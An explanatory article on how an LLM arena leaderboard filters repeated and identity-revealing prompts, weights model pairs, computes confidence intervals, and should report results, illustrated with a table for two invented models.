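A prompt that hundreds of visitors copy can have too much influence on a score, and a voter who knows which model wrote an answer may judge the name instead of the answer. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filters against both. It keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also uses an AI classifier to find conversations in which the user tries to reveal the model's identity, for example by asking its name, and removes the votes from them, which make up less than 4% of the total.

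Limiting repeated prompts also changes the prompt mix. If many people open with the same greeting, a ranking that discards most of those battles is less representative of what visitors type. That may be the right choice for a leaderboard meant to compare abilities, but the tester should make it when defining the mix and should finalize the filtering rules before anyone sees which model they help.

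In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently to all votes. The rankings barely changed, though scores based on few votes could move more. This does not show how the rankings would change without any filters.

### Give each pair of models a fair weight

Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, so some pairs have many more battles. To stop these pairs from dominating the scores, Arena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pair occurs.

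Suppose model A wins 60% of 900 battles against B and 40% of 100 battles against C. Its plain win rate is 58%. If both opponents count equally, it is 50%. To achieve this, each battle against C has to count nine times as much as a battle against B, so luck in those 100 battles now affects half the result. The number of equally weighted battles that would give the same precision is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = (900 × 1 + 100 × 9)² / (900 × 1² + 100 × 9²) = 360

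The 1,000 battles are therefore only as informative as 360, and the confidence interval is √(1,000/360), or about 1.67, times as wide. Arena also reported wider intervals and more ties after it improved its weighting in July 2025.

The weights help only because voters do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If they did, every pair of models would imply the same strengths, and the weights would only add noise. Arena says its scores remain unbiased however often it shows each model. The weights can correct for how often two models met, but not for prompts the models never received.

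Arena's closed-form confidence intervals, which replaced bootstrapping, take the weights into account. The formula combines how precisely the votes determine each score with how much individual votes vary. Arena found that the intervals closely matched the bootstrapped ones, so the change saves computing time but does not make the scores more accurate.

### Which steps have evidence behind them?

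Sample-size planning has the most direct support. Kotawala took three real pairs of models, drew 1,000 random samples of the planned size for each pair, and detected the difference between the models in about 80% of them, as intended. With samples 20% smaller, the detection rate fell below that target. Using the same questions for every model also makes comparisons more precise.

The other steps are reasonable precautions. Interleaving follows from basic experimental design, but the evidence that order matters comes from tests of computers, not from rankings of language models. Probes have detected changes at endpoints, but nobody has measured how much detecting them improves a ranking. Arena has not published a comparison of its filtered or reweighted rankings with an independent measure of quality. Records cannot improve a ranking by themselves, but they are needed to repeat the test or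 trace an error.

### Report more than one number

The table applies a reporting template to two invented models, Heron and Osprey, from a test of ten models. The tester chose half easy and half hard prompts and required a winner in every battle. Leads are in rating points, with 95% margins of error. A positive number means Heron is ahead.

| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | Dated snapshots on the developers' own endpoints, default settings |
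| Dates | 1–14 March, interleaved, no change in the probes |
| Rank and rank interval | Heron 2nd (1–4), Osprey 4th (2–5) |
| Direct battles | Heron won 5,200 of 10,000 |
| Lead without style control | +14 ±7 |
| Lead with style control | +5 ±7 |
| Lead on easy prompts, without style control | −7 ±10 |
| Lead on hard prompts, without style control | +35 ±10 |
| Repeat on 1–14 May with 10,000 new battles, without style control | +11 ±7 |
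| Votes to remove before the order reverses | 401 (4.0%) |

The rank intervals of Heron and Osprey, calculated by Arena's rule, overlap. But the direct battles are more informative about these two models, and they put Heron ahead by more than chance would explain. The repeat in May gave nearly the same lead, so a temporary fault in March is an unlikely cause. Heron won 400 more battles than Osprey, so a handful of careless votes could not have decided the result.

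Heron leads because of the hard prompts. It won 55% of the battles on hard prompts and 49% of those on easy ones, so it would lead on any mix where more than about a sixth of the prompts are hard. Someone who mostly asks easy questions has no clear reason to prefer either model.

With style control, the lead shrinks to 5 points and could be zero. Heron's answers may have won partly because they were longer or more heavily formatted, and the tester can't tell from the votes whether that made them more useful. The tester can calculate the lead with and without style control using Arena-Rank, LMArena's open-source ranking code, and should publish both results. The tester can then report that voters preferred Heron on this mix, mainly for hard prompts, but that its lead is uncertain after accounting for length and formatting.
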